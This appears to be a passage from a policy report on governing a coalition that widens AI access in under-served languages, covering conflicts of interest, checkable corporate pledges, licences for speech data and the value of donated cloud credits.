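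Later experiments show when disclosure works better. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure was more effective when advisees could pay to punish a biased adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that when advisers could choose whether to take on a conflict, the prospect of disclosing it led many to refuse it.

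Field results are weaker. In a randomised trial at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, Susannah Rose and colleagues (2021) sent patients letters about their doctors' payments from industry. The patients knew more about the payments afterwards but trusted their doctors about as much as before and kept their appointments.

Coalition members meet for years, can compare notes and have reputations to protect, so the coin experiment probably overstates the harm disclosure would do among them. But an official from a small ministry who asks a developer's engineer which speech model to use is in much the same position as the experiment's estimators, because the engineer has information that she lacks. The coalition can make disclosure more useful by having the secretariat, not the engineer, tell her about his interest, giving her a few days to decide, and paying for a second opinion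 from someone with nothing to sell.

### Recusal and separate panels

Recusal means that a member with a conflict takes no part in a decision. Gavi relies on it heavily because vaccine makers and the agencies that buy and deliver vaccines sit on its board. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, board members declare their interests every year and again when an agenda item affects them, and then recuse themselves. The minutes record who stepped aside, so outsiders can check whether members follow the rule.

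Recusal works well when a decision affects one member but badly when it affects half the board. For example, the 12-seat board from the discussion of voting rules might have the Gates Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation as two of its three funders, and two of its five government and community members might have Gates grants.

| Decision | Who would step aside | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| Paying one developer to store a dataset | That developer | 11 |
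| Moving the secretariat out of the Gates Foundation | The foundation and its two grantees | 9 |
| Making developers publish their scores for each language | Four developers and the OpenAI Foundation | 7 |
| Dividing the year's budget, if everyone with a stake steps aside | All of the above | 4 |

If seven members make a quorum, broad recusal would leave the board unable to pass a budget. The coalition can avoid this by requiring recusal only when a decision singles out a member, such as a contract, a grant or a complaint. Members could still vote on decisions that affect their whole group, and the rule that three of the five must also agree would protect everyone else. Publishing scores is a difficult case. The developers should probably stay out of that decision, because they would be voting on whether the public may see how well their own products work.

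Recusal also applies only to the vote, and a developer that leaves the room for it may have spent the previous month helping to draft the proposal. Panels of outsiders handle this better because they sort the proposals before the board sees them. The Global Fund sends funding requests to its Technical Review Panel, whose members serve as individuals and do not review requests from their own countries. Gavi has a similar committee of independent experts for countries' applications. A language coalition could have such a panel rank the proposals and let the board accept or return the ranking, but not substitute a proposal it prefers.

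Panels take money and time, and the experts are hard to find. Few people know both speech technology and Chittagonian, for example, and a good share of them have probably worked with a developer or received a grant from a signatory. If the coalition barred everyone with such ties, the panel would know very little about Chittagonian. The coalition could instead let one of these experts answer the panel's questions in writing while people without a conflict give the scores.

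### A pooled fund that someone else runs

With a pooled fund, donors put their money into one account and an outside body makes the grants. If Masakhane were funded this way, no single donor could easily threaten to withdraw its money. Humanity AI partly uses this arrangement. It began in October 2025, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, and its ten foundations plan to spend $500 million over five years. The Associated Press describes their aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over the direction of AI. Early grantees include AI Now, which studies AI's social effects, and a civil rights project at Howard University's law school.

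Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors is the initiative's fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that holds the money and employs the staff for a project that has no legal entity of its own. The foundations also still make their own grants, and the pooled fund seems to be much smaller than those grants. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* puts the fund's first round at $18 million, under 4% of the $500 million total.

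Humanity AI does not appear to have published a rule on company money. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* invites further funders without excluding companies. Developers are absent because the founders chose other foundations, and nothing in the announcement would stop a later board from accepting money from Google. Foundations can also have ties to developers. The Mozilla Foundation, one of the founders, has a subsidiary that makes Firefox and has long earned most of its income from a search agreement with Google. If the language coalition wants to restrict company money, it should state whether the limit covers a company's foundation, shares in the company and income from it.

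A fiscal sponsor charges a fee, often 5% to 10% of the money it manages, though large funds can negotiate. On $50 million a year, even 5% would be $2.5 million, well above Masakhane's yearly grant. Donors also lose control and some of the credit. The sponsor depends on donors for future business, so it isn't wholly neutral.

The greatest difficulty for an AI access coalition is that much of what developers offer can't be pooled. A fund manager can give a dollar from Anthropic to any project, but Claude credits only help projects that use Claude. The coalition could ask each developer for some cash alongside its credits and let the fund manager decide which projects get either. A developer would still know that its credits led to its own product, but it could no longer steer them to the most promising future customers.

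### Excluding a company

Excluding a company removes the conflict altogether. WHO does not work with the tobacco or arms industries. Its framework also bars a company from funding a project if it has a direct commercial interest in the outcome, with exceptions for developing medical products. Applied strictly to the language commitment, that rule would stop Google from paying for a benchmark on which its own models compete.

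The Global Fund's partnership with Heineken shows what can happen when nobody screens a partner early enough. In January 2018 the fund announced that the brewer would share its logistics expertise to help medicines reach remote parts of Africa. Public health groups objected that alcohol raises the risk of tuberculosis and HIV, two of the three diseases the fund exists to fight, and that the partnership would improve the brewer's image. At the end of March the fund suspended the partnership, citing reports that Heineken's use of women to promote beer exposed them to sexual exploitation and health risks.

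Heineken had no seat on the board and no say over grants, so recusal would have changed nothing. Its interest was in being associated with the fund. The fund lost the logistics help and took two months of criticism, which it might have avoided by asking the objectors' questions before the announcement. It also never settled the argument about alcohol, because it suspended the company over its conduct, not its product. A general ban on brewers would have raised awkward questions for donors too. The Gates Foundation's trust, for example, held $140 million of shares in the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev in mid-2026.

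Tobacco companies are a poor comparison for AI developers, because cigarettes only make WHO's task harder, while the language commitment aims to get people to use AI. Suspending members for their conduct is a better model. A developer might use recordings for something the speakers had refused, or publish false scores. The coalition should decide in advance which conduct warrants suspension, who rules on it and how a company can return. Otherwise it will have to make these decisions under pressure, perhaps in a case against the member that supplies half its computing power.

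### What the goal needs from developers

The usual argument against strict rules is only partly right, and it is stronger for some tasks than for others. The argument is that the developers have the models, data and staff, so a coalition without them would have no conflicts of interest to register but also no tools.

Recording speech does not require a frontier developer. Universities and groups such as AI4Bharat and Masakhane already do it, though Google's money made Project Vaani much larger than most of them could have afforded. Writing a test mainly takes speakers and linguists, and outsiders can usually pay to run it on a commercial model unless the company's terms forbid it. But only the developer can train its leading model on the recordings. Local builders can adapt openly released models instead, which may be enough for a crop advice line. However, many of the 3.4 billion will first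 use AI in a large company's product, where a dataset will help them only if that company uses it.

The goal needs the developers' participation, but it is much less clear that it needs their votes. Anthropic supports NextLadder Ventures without a planned board seat, PULSE's donors let a council choose the health departments, and vaccine manufacturers kept selling to Gavi after they left its executive committee, though Gavi was paying them. Each of these examples is small or involves a customer, and none shows that a company would lend its best engineers for five years to a body in which it had no vote. Companies without a say may send junior staff or give what they can most easily spare.

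Developers should also be part of the discussion because their engineers are often the first to notice a faulty test, such as one whose answers were already in the training data. The coalition could therefore let developers speak on everything and vote on everything except contracts that involve them, the publication of their scores and the ranking of languages. The OpenAI Foundation would follow the same rule.

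If one company left over these terms, the others could continue and the data would stay open to everyone. If every developer left, the recordings would reach the most widely used models only when the companies expected to profit, and speakers of smaller languages could wait a long time. The founders should therefore ask the developers about the terms now, while the charter is a draft and a refusal would do less harm.

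## Writing pledges that outsiders can check

A pledge is checkable if someone with no contacts inside the company, such as a journalist in Accra, could tell whether the company had kept it. If the secretariat asks each developer what it will contribute to the language commitment, at least one will probably reply that it plans to expand its support for African languages. Although nobody could object to that plan, it would be impossible to show in 2031 that the company had failed to carry it out.

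### The parts of a pledge

According to the Gates Foundation's text, some partners will "integrate open data into models". The table rewrites that phrase as a pledge by an imaginary developer, Company A, with invented numbers.

| Part | What an outsider needs to know | Invented pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Which legal body owes the result | Company A itself, not its charitable foundation |
| What | The action, and the product it changes | Train its free phone assistant on the coalition's open recordings of Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic, Chittagonian and Zarma |
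| How much | The level that counts as success | The assistant gets no more than 15% of spoken words wrong in each language |
| By when | A final date and at least one earlier one | 30% by 30 June 2028, and 15% by 30 June 2029 |
| From which baseline | The starting point on the same test | Between 35% and 70% wrong in October 2027 |
| New money | What the company was already spending | $6 million in cash over two years, on top of the existing $2 million a year |
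| Who verifies | Who runs the test, and who pays them | A university that takes no money from Company A and publishes every score |
| What follows a miss | Who does what, and how soon | Company A explains itself publicly within 60 days and pays outside builders $500,000 for each language that missed |

Company A would have reasons to prefer looser wording in almost every row. For example, if the 15% target applied to the average of the five languages rather than "in each language", the assistant could meet it while getting 55% of words wrong in Zarma, as long as it got only 5% wrong in each of Hausa, Yoruba, Amharic and Chittagonian.

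The pledge names the free phone assistant because a company could otherwise train a research model on the recordings, publish a paper and leave the product people use unchanged. It names the company because a foundation can sign in a developer's place without binding the developer, as the OpenAI Foundation did.

The baseline stops a company from promising what it has already achieved. If Company A's assistant already got only 14% of Hausa words wrong in October 2027, its Hausa target would require no improvement. Both measurements also have to use the same kind of recording. If the 2027 test used callers on bad phone lines and the 2029 test used students in a quiet studio, the error rate would fall sharply even if the assistant had not changed.

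The hardest thing to check is whether the money is new. Company A was already spending $2 million a year on this work, so a pledge of "$8 million over four years" would sound generous but add nothing. Outsiders would need to know the earlier spending to notice, and companies rarely publish it. Company A may also not want rivals to learn its speech budget. An auditor could review the figures in confidence and publish one sentence confirming the increase. The pledge requires cash partly because people can dispute what donated credits are worth.

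The penalty looks weak. Missing five languages would cost Company A $2.5 million, which a frontier developer would hardly notice, so the pressure to deliver would have to come mainly from the public explanation. A penalty large enough to hurt would probably stop the company from signing. The pneumococcal vaccine scheme had an easier task because it was paying the companies, so a manufacturer that delivered no doses earned none of the top-up. A coalition that receives gifts has no payment to withhold, but it can withdraw the right to use its name in marketing, which might matter to companies that are going public.

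COVAX shows why naming who must deliver matters as much as setting a number. Its dose target had an amount and a date, so everyone could see that it was missed. But the target belonged to the partnership as a whole, and no member owed a specific share of it.

A pledge to record speech needs different units. A contractor could deliver 10,000 hours of Hausa by recording a few newsreaders, but a model trained on those recordings would still struggle with the speech of a farmer in a market. CODI has published a report on the minimum dataset a language needs to take part in AI, which could give drafters a starting point for defining a usable hour. The pledge could then specify the number of speakers, their ages and regions, and the share who speak over a phone.

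To avoid problems under competition law, each developer should write its pledge alone and send it to the secretariat, which can publish all the pledges on the same day.

### The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI

Two years before the language commitment, eight AI and technology companies made numerical pledges as part of the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, launched the partnership in New York on 23 September 2024. The table draws on the U.S. Department of State's fact sheet *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024), which lists what each company offered.

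| Company | Main commitments | What makes them hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $10 million in cloud credits, and free AI training for 2 million people by 2025 | The credits have no end date |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million in access to Claude for government projects | A maximum but no minimum, and no date |
| Google | $120 million for AI training and $275 million for other AI work, of which $10 million supports the agreement with the State Department | Most of the money is for Google's wider programmes |
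| IBM | Up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028, and AI training for 2 million people by 2026 | Both extend existing programmes |
| Meta | More than $10 million in 2024 and 2025 | It includes advertising credits and training on Meta's own models |
| Microsoft | More than $12 billion in 2024 and 2025 for data centres, connectivity and skills in developing countries | Data centres also earn money from paying customers |
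| Nvidia | $10 million a year in training | No end date |
| OpenAI | An initial $1 million in credits for using its models | No date, and no figure after the first $1 million |

The partnership's headline figure was "more than $100 million", but the fact sheet doesn't break it down. The dollar amounts in the table total about $12.5 billion, 96% of it from Microsoft. Without Microsoft, the total is $472 million. If Google's share is also limited to the $10 million it set aside for the agreement, the total falls to $87 million with one year of Nvidia's training, or $107 million with three. Adding $33 million that the State Department hoped to spend itself brings the $87 million to $120 million. The organisers could have meant any of these totals, so an outsider checking in 2026 whether the $100 million had arrived would first have to guess what it included.

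It isn't even clear who owed the money. In the fact sheet, the department and the companies commit it "together". In a later flyer inviting people to apply for help, the U.S. Department of State wrote only that the members had "announced plans to provide" it.

Nvidia's announcement doesn't match the government's. In *NVIDIA Partners for Globally Inclusive AI in US Government Initiative*, Berry (2024) promised about $10 million in free training, with no mention of a yearly sum. At $10 million a year, the total over three years would be $30 million. Berry also listed Apple as a member, which would make nine companies. These discrepancies look like drafting slips between two press offices working to the same deadline, and a single signed schedule would have prevented them.

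### Two targets that companies say they met

At least two of the numbers in the partnership's list got a public follow-up, and both were older than the partnership. Amazon had promised to train 2 million people by 2025 through its AI Ready programme, as Campus Technology's *Amazon Pledges to Train 2 Million People in AI Skills by 2025* (2023) reported ten months before Blinken's launch. The State Department's list appears to repeat that promise. Maureen Lonergan, a vice-president at Amazon Web Services, later wrote that the company had reached 2 million people at the end of 2024, a year early.

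Amazon finished early if "by 2025" meant the end of 2025, and exactly on time if it meant before 2025 began. Either way, Amazon kept its promise by its own count. But the target was worldwide, so the total doesn't show how many of the 2 million people live in the developing countries the partnership was for. IBM's total of 2 million has the same problem, and anyone who took a course from each company would be counted twice if the totals were added.

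Microsoft's pledge was more ambitious. In 2022 it promised to extend internet access to 250 million people by the end of 2025. The partnership's list included the same target and specified that 100 million of those people would be in Africa. Microsoft's *Celebrating 250 million* (2026) reports that the company extended access to more than 299 million people, including more than 124 million in Africa. If the figures are right, the company beat its total target by about a fifth and its African target by about a quarter.

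The two figures measure different things, though. The 250 million in the partnership's list were people in the Global South, meaning poorer countries, while the 299 million are "worldwide". Microsoft also promised internet access but reported "connectivity coverage", which includes a woman whose village gets a signal even if she has no phone. The difference matters for AI use. Microsoft estimates that 12% of people in Zambia use generative AI, compared with 34% of those with internet access, which implies that only about a third of Zambians are online. The company says its next phase will concentrate on adoption and use.

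None of this means Microsoft missed its target. It set a number and a deadline three years away, reported its results against them and named several of the local providers it worked with, which is more than most members of the partnership have done. But the company did its own counting, and an independent check in two or three countries would have cost little compared with the networks.

Microsoft's $12 billion pledge is harder to check. In *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, Microsoft reported investing more than $8 billion in one fiscal year in data centres serving the Global South. Its fiscal year runs from July to June, while the pledge covered two calendar years and included connectivity and training as well as data centres. The company may well have spent $12 billion or more, but outsiders cannot tell from these two figures. The total also reveals little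 about any one place, because Microsoft could reach it without, for example, the $1 billion data centre it had planned to open in Kenya in May 2026. *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) cites reporting by Semafor that construction there had not begun.

Both companies kept records because each had made a promise under its own name before the government asked. It is difficult to see what the partnership added to either.

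### What became of the partnership

The State Department had also said it intended to provide $10 million, "subject to the availability of funds", and planned another $23 million that depended on Congress. About $1.3 million of this was for a responsible-AI programme at USAID, the American aid agency.

In January 2025 the department invited expressions of interest from people who wanted to use what the companies were offering, but did not specify what that was. Vota (2025) wrote in *Apply Now*, on the technology and development blog ICTworks, that the call "probably" concerned Anthropic's $1 million in Claude access, and that the terms suggested at least one project leader should have a government affiliation. The deadline was 31 January, eleven days after a new American administration took office.

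The government later shut down USAID. By January 2026 Okolo was listing the partnership among programmes with "unclear status", and later in the same text she called it inoperational. No public report appears to account for the $100 million or name the projects that received help.

This is weak evidence about the companies. Anthropic may have given out all its credits, and $1 million is too small a sum for a press release. A joint report was naturally the job of the convenor, a government department whose political leaders changed within four months. The eight companies could have published one without the department, but seem not to have.

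A coalition can protect itself fairly easily against losing its convenor. It can keep the list of pledges somewhere that does not depend on one government or funder, and require each member to publish its own progress on a fixed day each year. If the convenor disappears, readers can still find eight separate reports. The Gates Foundation plans to exist until 2045, so the language commitment is unlikely to lose its convenor in the same way, but the foundation's priorities could change.

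### The Antalya AI Pledge

The organisers of the Antalya AI Pledge made different choices. Türkiye, host of the 2026 UN climate conference (COP31), launched the pledge on 16 November 2026 with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. The pledge is mostly about AI's environmental impact and its use against climate change. It also covers help for poorer countries with computing, data and training, so it overlaps with the access programmes but is not one itself.

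According to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026), the pledge describes its aims as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and creates no new obligations. It is stricter than the language commitment in two ways. Companies and other non-government endorsers must pick at least one commitment, and endorsers are invited to take stock at every UN climate conference until 2030. ITU publishes the list of endorsers.

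The launch announcement was firmer than the terms. WAM's *COP31’s Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence’s climate footprint* (2026) reported that signatories would commit to "measurable actions" in line with recognised standards. Calling actions measurable does not require anyone to measure them, and an endorser could choose one modest commitment and set no figure. Jill McArdle of the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels warned that the pledge could become a green label for carrying on as before.

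The pledge opened with 80 to 90 endorsements, about ten of them from countries. Alibaba was the only large technology company among the endorsers. Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, the United States, China and the European Union among the absentees. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon did not sign either. Endorsement stays open until the next conference, COP32, so the list may still grow.

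The World Business Council for Sustainable Development did sign, and its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, but its signature is no substitute for theirs. A business association can encourage its members but cannot move their data centres onto cleaner power. If any of the three companies later claims the council's signature as its own, the pledge's secretariat should correct the claim.

Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but has its own climate target, to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. The target has an owner, an amount, a baseline and a date, so an outsider can check it more easily than anything in Antalya's general text. Its weakness is that it limits the emissions from each unit of electricity, not total emissions, and Amazon is building data centres quickly. If Amazon's electricity use tripled, a 65% cut in intensity would leave the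 emissions from it 5% higher than in 2019. A language pledge could go wrong in the same way, for instance if a developer promised to halve the error rate per recording while the number of speakers its assistant misunderstood kept rising.

### Loose pledges and strict ones

A pledge's subject probably affects who signs it more than its wording does, though people who draft joint commitments often assume that looser wording attracts more members. The Antalya pledge obliged nobody to do anything, yet the largest American firms did not sign it. The language commitment is even looser, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic joined it. Better speech recognition in Hausa brings a developer new users, while cleaner power for its data centres may raise its costs. The US government's absence from the climate talks may also have made signing the Antalya pledge awkward. These explanations are guesses,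 because Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' requests for comment.

Asking for numbers does not always drive members away either. ITU's *Wanted* (2024) invited organisations to submit quantifiable pledges to Partner2Connect, a coalition that aims to get everyone online by 2030, and promised to announce the validated ones at a summit in Geneva. The mobile industry had committed over $9 billion more to the effort shortly before, at a trade fair in Barcelona. In July 2026 ITU announced that total commitments had passed $100 billion.

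Partner2Connect has an advantage that a language coalition would lack, because mobile operators build networks to earn money and can pledge investments they were already planning. Validation before an announcement can confirm that a pledge includes a number but not that it will be delivered, and the $100 billion is a total of pledges. Still, the total suggests that companies are willing to state an amount if they can choose it themselves. The eight companies in the American partnership also chose their own amounts, but they mostly left out a starting point, a division between new and old money, and any consequence for falling short.

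Whether a loose or a strict pledge achieves more depends on how far its signatories follow through, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose sixty organisations sign a loose text and each does a tenth of what it could. Together they achieve as much as six organisations making a full effort. Eight organisations that sign a strict text and do nine-tenths of what they could achieve as much as a little over seven. If the loose signatories do 15% instead of 10%, they achieve as much as nine, which is more than the strict group. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the members are far from equal. If most Hausa speakers use AI through one company's assistant, that company's pledge matters more for them than the rest of the list.

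Loosely worded pledges have advantages that such calculations leave out. Small research groups can join without a lawyer, and before the large members have settled the details. A strict pledge in September 2026 would have needed numbers drafted in advance, presumably by the foundation and the developers. The drawback of loose wording is that a company gets most of the credit on the day it signs. After that, a demand for specifics looks like a change to the deal, and a signatory can fairly answer that it never agreed to that change.

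A company that expects a penalty for missing a strict pledge will promise what it was going to do anyway, or something easy to count. Amazon may have finished early because demand for the courses surprised everyone, as Lonergan says, or because the target was low. A developer might also prefer to promise 10,000 hours of recordings, which it can simply buy, over a health line that midwives in Chittagong find useful, which might not work. Requiring companies to state a baseline and how much of the money is new would expose promises of work already planned, but would do little to stop companies from choosing what is easy to count. To prevent that, users have to help choose what the pledge is about, for example through a requirements list like the one DNDi draws up before it develops a drug.

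The language commitment can combine a general statement that stays open to anyone with a separate pledge from each signatory, filed by September 2027, when the governance is due. The secretariat would publish all the pledges in a single table with the same eight columns, leaving blank any column a member had not filled in. Empty cells beside Google's name would be more embarrassing than a vague paragraph, and they would take the secretariat no extra work. Signatories that filed no pledge by the deadline could move to a separate list of supporters. They would still be welcome at meetings but could no longer describe themselves as partners in the goal.

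The full form would be too much work for a research group of five people. It could promise 200 hours of transcribed Luganda speech by the end of 2028, name the person responsible and leave out the auditor. Its grant agreement probably contains most of this already. The coalition could reserve the full form for companies, governments and any organisation that pledges more than, say, $1 million.

The secretariat also needs a rule for adding up pledges, because the shared goal is a number of people. Suppose a foundation pays for recordings of Chittagonian, a developer trains its assistant on them and a health charity opens a phone line that uses the assistant. Each could truthfully claim to have helped the language's 13 million speakers, and adding the three claims would give 39 million. The secretariat should count each language's speakers once, and only when someone has shown that a tool works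 for them. It could then compare the total with 3.4 billion every year and tell the members which languages nobody has promised to cover.

Pledges about AI will also go out of date faster than pledges about vaccines. A developer that promises to improve a named model may retire it before the deadline, and a target that looked hard in 2027 may be trivial by 2029. Pledges should therefore describe the service people get and leave the choice of model to the company. Members should be able to replace a pledge with one at least as demanding if the old wording stays on the same page as the new, with the date and reason for the change.

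## Setting the terms for data, models and donated AI services

If a developer pledges 10,000 hours of Hausa recordings and delivers them all, the coalition's members still have to decide who may use the recordings, whether the speakers earn anything when a company profits from them, and what a clinic will pay for the resulting assistant once the free period ends. They set these terms in licences and contracts, and mistakes are hard to undo. A company that has lawfully copied an open dataset can keep using it, and a ministry that has trained 400 nurses on one assistant will be slow to switch to another.

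### Who may use a recording

Several people and organisations can have a claim to the same hour of recorded Hausa. In many countries, a recording that identifies the speaker is personal data, and the speaker can withdraw consent. The contractor that made the recording may own the copyright unless its contract transfers it. The funder can set the licence as a condition of the grant. Millions of other Hausa speakers had no part in the recording but may feel that the language is theirs too. Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*, says that her team at the Masakhane hub often asks who owns a language and who can give permission to record it, and that she does not have the answer. She wants state-recognised language councils to take part, and notes that a chief or village head may also have to agree.

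The language commitment promises open licences, which give everyone permission in advance. The Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY) only requires users to credit the source, and under CC0 the creators give up their rights altogether. Google and a student in Zaria can therefore both download the recordings without negotiating.

The African law scholars Okorie and Omino (2025) object to licences that treat a student and Google alike. Their paper, *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, describes four friends who build a dataset covering 20 African languages. The friends' funder releases it under CC0, and a global technology company uses it to make a translation tool that local schools cannot afford. The story draws on the scholars' conversations with African researchers and does not name a real company. The four friends also still have their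 dataset after the company copies it.

Any harm comes from how quickly a rich company can move. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, argues that such a company can combine open recordings with its own data and computing power, and reach African customers before a local firm has raised the money to start. A Hausa speaker who gets a working assistant three years sooner may think this is fair, but a start-up in Kano will not. People who want a language's speakers to be well served will tend to favour open licences, while those who want the speakers to own the industry that serves them will tend to favour conditions.

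Communities that contribute data disagree about the terms for its use. More than half a million people have contributed to Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer speech project. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that after generative AI arrived, some of the communities involved still preferred fully open licences, while others wanted more transparency, control or payment.

### Four sets of terms

Okorie and Omino led drafting of the Nwulite Obodo licence, which gives users in poorer countries easier terms. Lelapa AI, a South African research lab that has signed the language commitment, developed the Esethu licence. Each provider on Mozilla Data Collective's platform chooses a licence for its own data.

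| Terms | Researcher in Nairobi | Company selling a product in Nairobi | Company selling a product in California | Where any payment goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard open licence (CC BY) | Free, with credit | Free, with credit | Free, with credit | No payment |
| Nwulite Obodo | Free, with credit; adapted data must keep the same licence | Free, but accounts differ on whether it may sell at home | Must first give whatever payment or benefit the provider asks for | The dataset's provider |
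| Esethu | Free, with credit; adapted data must keep the same licence | Needs a commercial licence, with no fee if the company counts as African | Needs a commercial licence and pays a fee | New recordings, mainly in the same language |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Provider decides | Provider decides | Provider decides | The provider, which keeps the whole licence fee |

Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, a community could ask for benefits other than money, such as computers or a share in building the product. The first dataset to use the licence contains speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million Kenyans speak. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. As of April 2026, no other dataset used the licence, according to a Mozilla-commissioned report by Tarkowski, who is sympathetic to the experiment.

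It is unclear whether the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License lets a company in Kisumu sell a Dholuo assistant to Kenyans. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries can sell products only outside the developing world. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, the Nairobi research centre that Omino directs, gives the same account. But Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. If the first reading is right, the licence blocks the local business it should help. The licence needs redrafting before a coalition relies on it, because its own designers and a friendly expert read it differently.

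Dividing users by their country's income also causes problems. The extra duties fall on users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income, whether or not they sell anything. A linguist in Leipzig would therefore owe the Dholuo community something, while Alibaba would owe nothing because, as Tarkowski notes, the duties do not apply to China. If a developing country's income rises above the threshold, its users have five years to comply.

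The Esethu licence distinguishes between African and non-African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if Africans hold the largest share of it. An American-owned firm registered and headquartered in Nairobi would qualify, but an Indian start-up would not.

Fees from Esethu licences have to pay for more recordings, but they may not pay for many. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with ten hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight people, and projects that licence fees could expand such a dataset to 893 hours within a year. The projection assumes that the first month's fees equal 1% of the original cost and that fees then grow by 20% a quarter. On those assumptions, a year's fees come to about 16% of the original cost, enough for less than two more hours at the same price. Reaching 893 hours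 would require far cheaper recording or far more customers.

A buyer won't pay much more than it would cost to record the language again. A developer that dislikes the fee for Hausa recordings can easily hire its own speakers. The last speakers of Tjwao could ask almost any price for recordings, but few companies would want to buy them. For most speakers, a decent wage on the day of recording is probably worth more than a promise of royalties.

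Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) leave ownership with the provider, who can charge for access. According to the Mozilla Foundation, buyers pay a separate 5% fee to the platform. The foundation also announced that, since October 2025, developers must open an account and accept the platform's terms to download Common Voice, which is still under CC0. Those terms forbid any attempt to identify a speaker. A coalition could copy this arrangement, which protects speakers without charging the student in Zaria. Providers should keep their own copies, though, since Mozilla may close the platform with or without notice.

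Registration also has a legal advantage, because a contract binds whoever accepted it, whatever copyright law allows. Copyright may not let a dataset's owner forbid AI training everywhere. European Union law, for example, lets companies mine material they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved its rights. Lawyers also disagree about whether a model trained on a dataset counts as an adaptation of it. If it doesn't, a rule that adaptations must keep the same licence doesn't apply to the model. Neither copyright nor a contract helps much if nobody can tell that a company used the recordings, and a finished model does not come with a list of its sources.

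### LINGUA Africa

LINGUA Africa's organisers mostly settled the licence question before anyone applied. In the call for proposals, Microsoft wrote that all supported projects would be expected to contribute openly licensed resources. It did not name a licence or say whether Nwulite Obodo or Esethu terms would qualify. Neither would under the usual definition of open data, which rules out discrimination between users, although Tarkowski regards Nwulite Obodo as a form of open licence. Okorie has argued that funders of African datasets, who typically require CC0, should let the people who make the data choose the licence.

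The Masakhane African Languages Hub received more than 800 applications and selected 26 projects, about one in thirty, which left applicants little room to argue. A small research group facing those odds is unlikely to start by disputing the licence.

The awards could also undermine one community's choice of licence. At least four of the 26 projects on Microsoft's list cover Dholuo. Once they release open Dholuo resources, a company in California can train on those and ignore the existing dataset, whose makers chose the Nwulite Obodo licence. The new data may cover different subjects, and nobody can give one group of Dholuo speakers a veto over all the others. But a funder could at least consult the makers of an existing dataset before paying for an open substitute.

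An open licence seems the best default for the language commitment, provided speakers know before they record that anyone, including the largest companies, may use their voices. Communities that want conditions should be able to choose them and still get funding. The coalition can ask for more from its own developers through their pledges. Google, for example, could promise to keep a Hausa health line free for public clinics for five years in return for the Hausa recordings. Meta and DeepSeek have not signed, so they would owe nothing, but a local firm would not have to study three licences to find out what it may sell.

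### What a donated credit is worth

LINGUA Africa pays its grantees partly in cloud computing credits from Microsoft and Google. A project that collects data could ask for about $50,000 in cash and $50,000 in credits, and one that deploys a tool could ask for up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in credits. Some winners receive only credits, which can pay for training a speech model but not for an Awngi speaker's time.

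API credits work similarly. They are prepaid use of a company's AI models through its programming interface, which lets a clinic's software send a question to the model and receive an answer. Companies usually value credits at list price, which is what a paying customer would owe for the same use.

The cost to the company is hard to determine because it depends on whether its computers are busy. If they would otherwise sit idle at night, serving one more clinic costs little more than the electricity. If they are full, the company has to turn away a paying customer, and the gift costs it nearly the list price. The value to the clinic depends on how much it uses before the credits expire and what it could have bought elsewhere. Suppose a company announces a gift of $10,000 in credits, the clinic uses $7,000 before they expire, and a rival would have done the same work for 60% of the price.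 The credits saved the clinic $4,200. If the company's cost was 40% of list price, the gift cost it $2,800.

A coalition that adds credits to cash at list price will overstate its resources. It could publish credits in a separate column and count only those that recipients have used. It could also ask companies to pledge an amount of service, such as a million answered calls, because the amount a dollar of credit buys changes with prices. If a company halved its prices every year, the same dollar would buy eight times as much in the fourth year as in the first. Recipients would then benefit from waiting to use their credits, which is one reason for them to resist short expiry dates.

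### When the credits run out

The AWS Health Impact Initiative is an example of the terms a small recipient may be offered. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has committed $100 million in AI and cloud resources over five years to health organisations that serve people with poor access to care. According to iAfrica, first awards are worth up to $10,000 in credits, which are generally valid for 12 months and extendable to 24. AWS reviews applications every week. If AWS gave only full first awards, the $100 million would cover 10,000 of them, though larger awards may follow.

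An earlier AWS health programme gave much larger awards to fewer organisations. By the time AWS added $20 million to it, 229 organisations had shared more than $30 million, an average of over $130,000 each, and a single award could reach $250,000 in credits, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AWS commits additional $20M to health equity initiative*. A small first award lets a clinic test an idea within weeks and costs little if the idea fails, but it is much less useful if the idea works.

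The table shows what happens to a $10,000 award at three levels of use.

| Monthly use | After 12 months | If AWS extends the credits to 24 months | Yearly bill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $4,800 used and $5,200 lost | $9,600 used and $400 lost | $4,800 |
| $1,000 | Credits gone after 10 months | No difference | $12,000 |
| $2,500 | Credits gone after 4 months | No difference | $30,000 |

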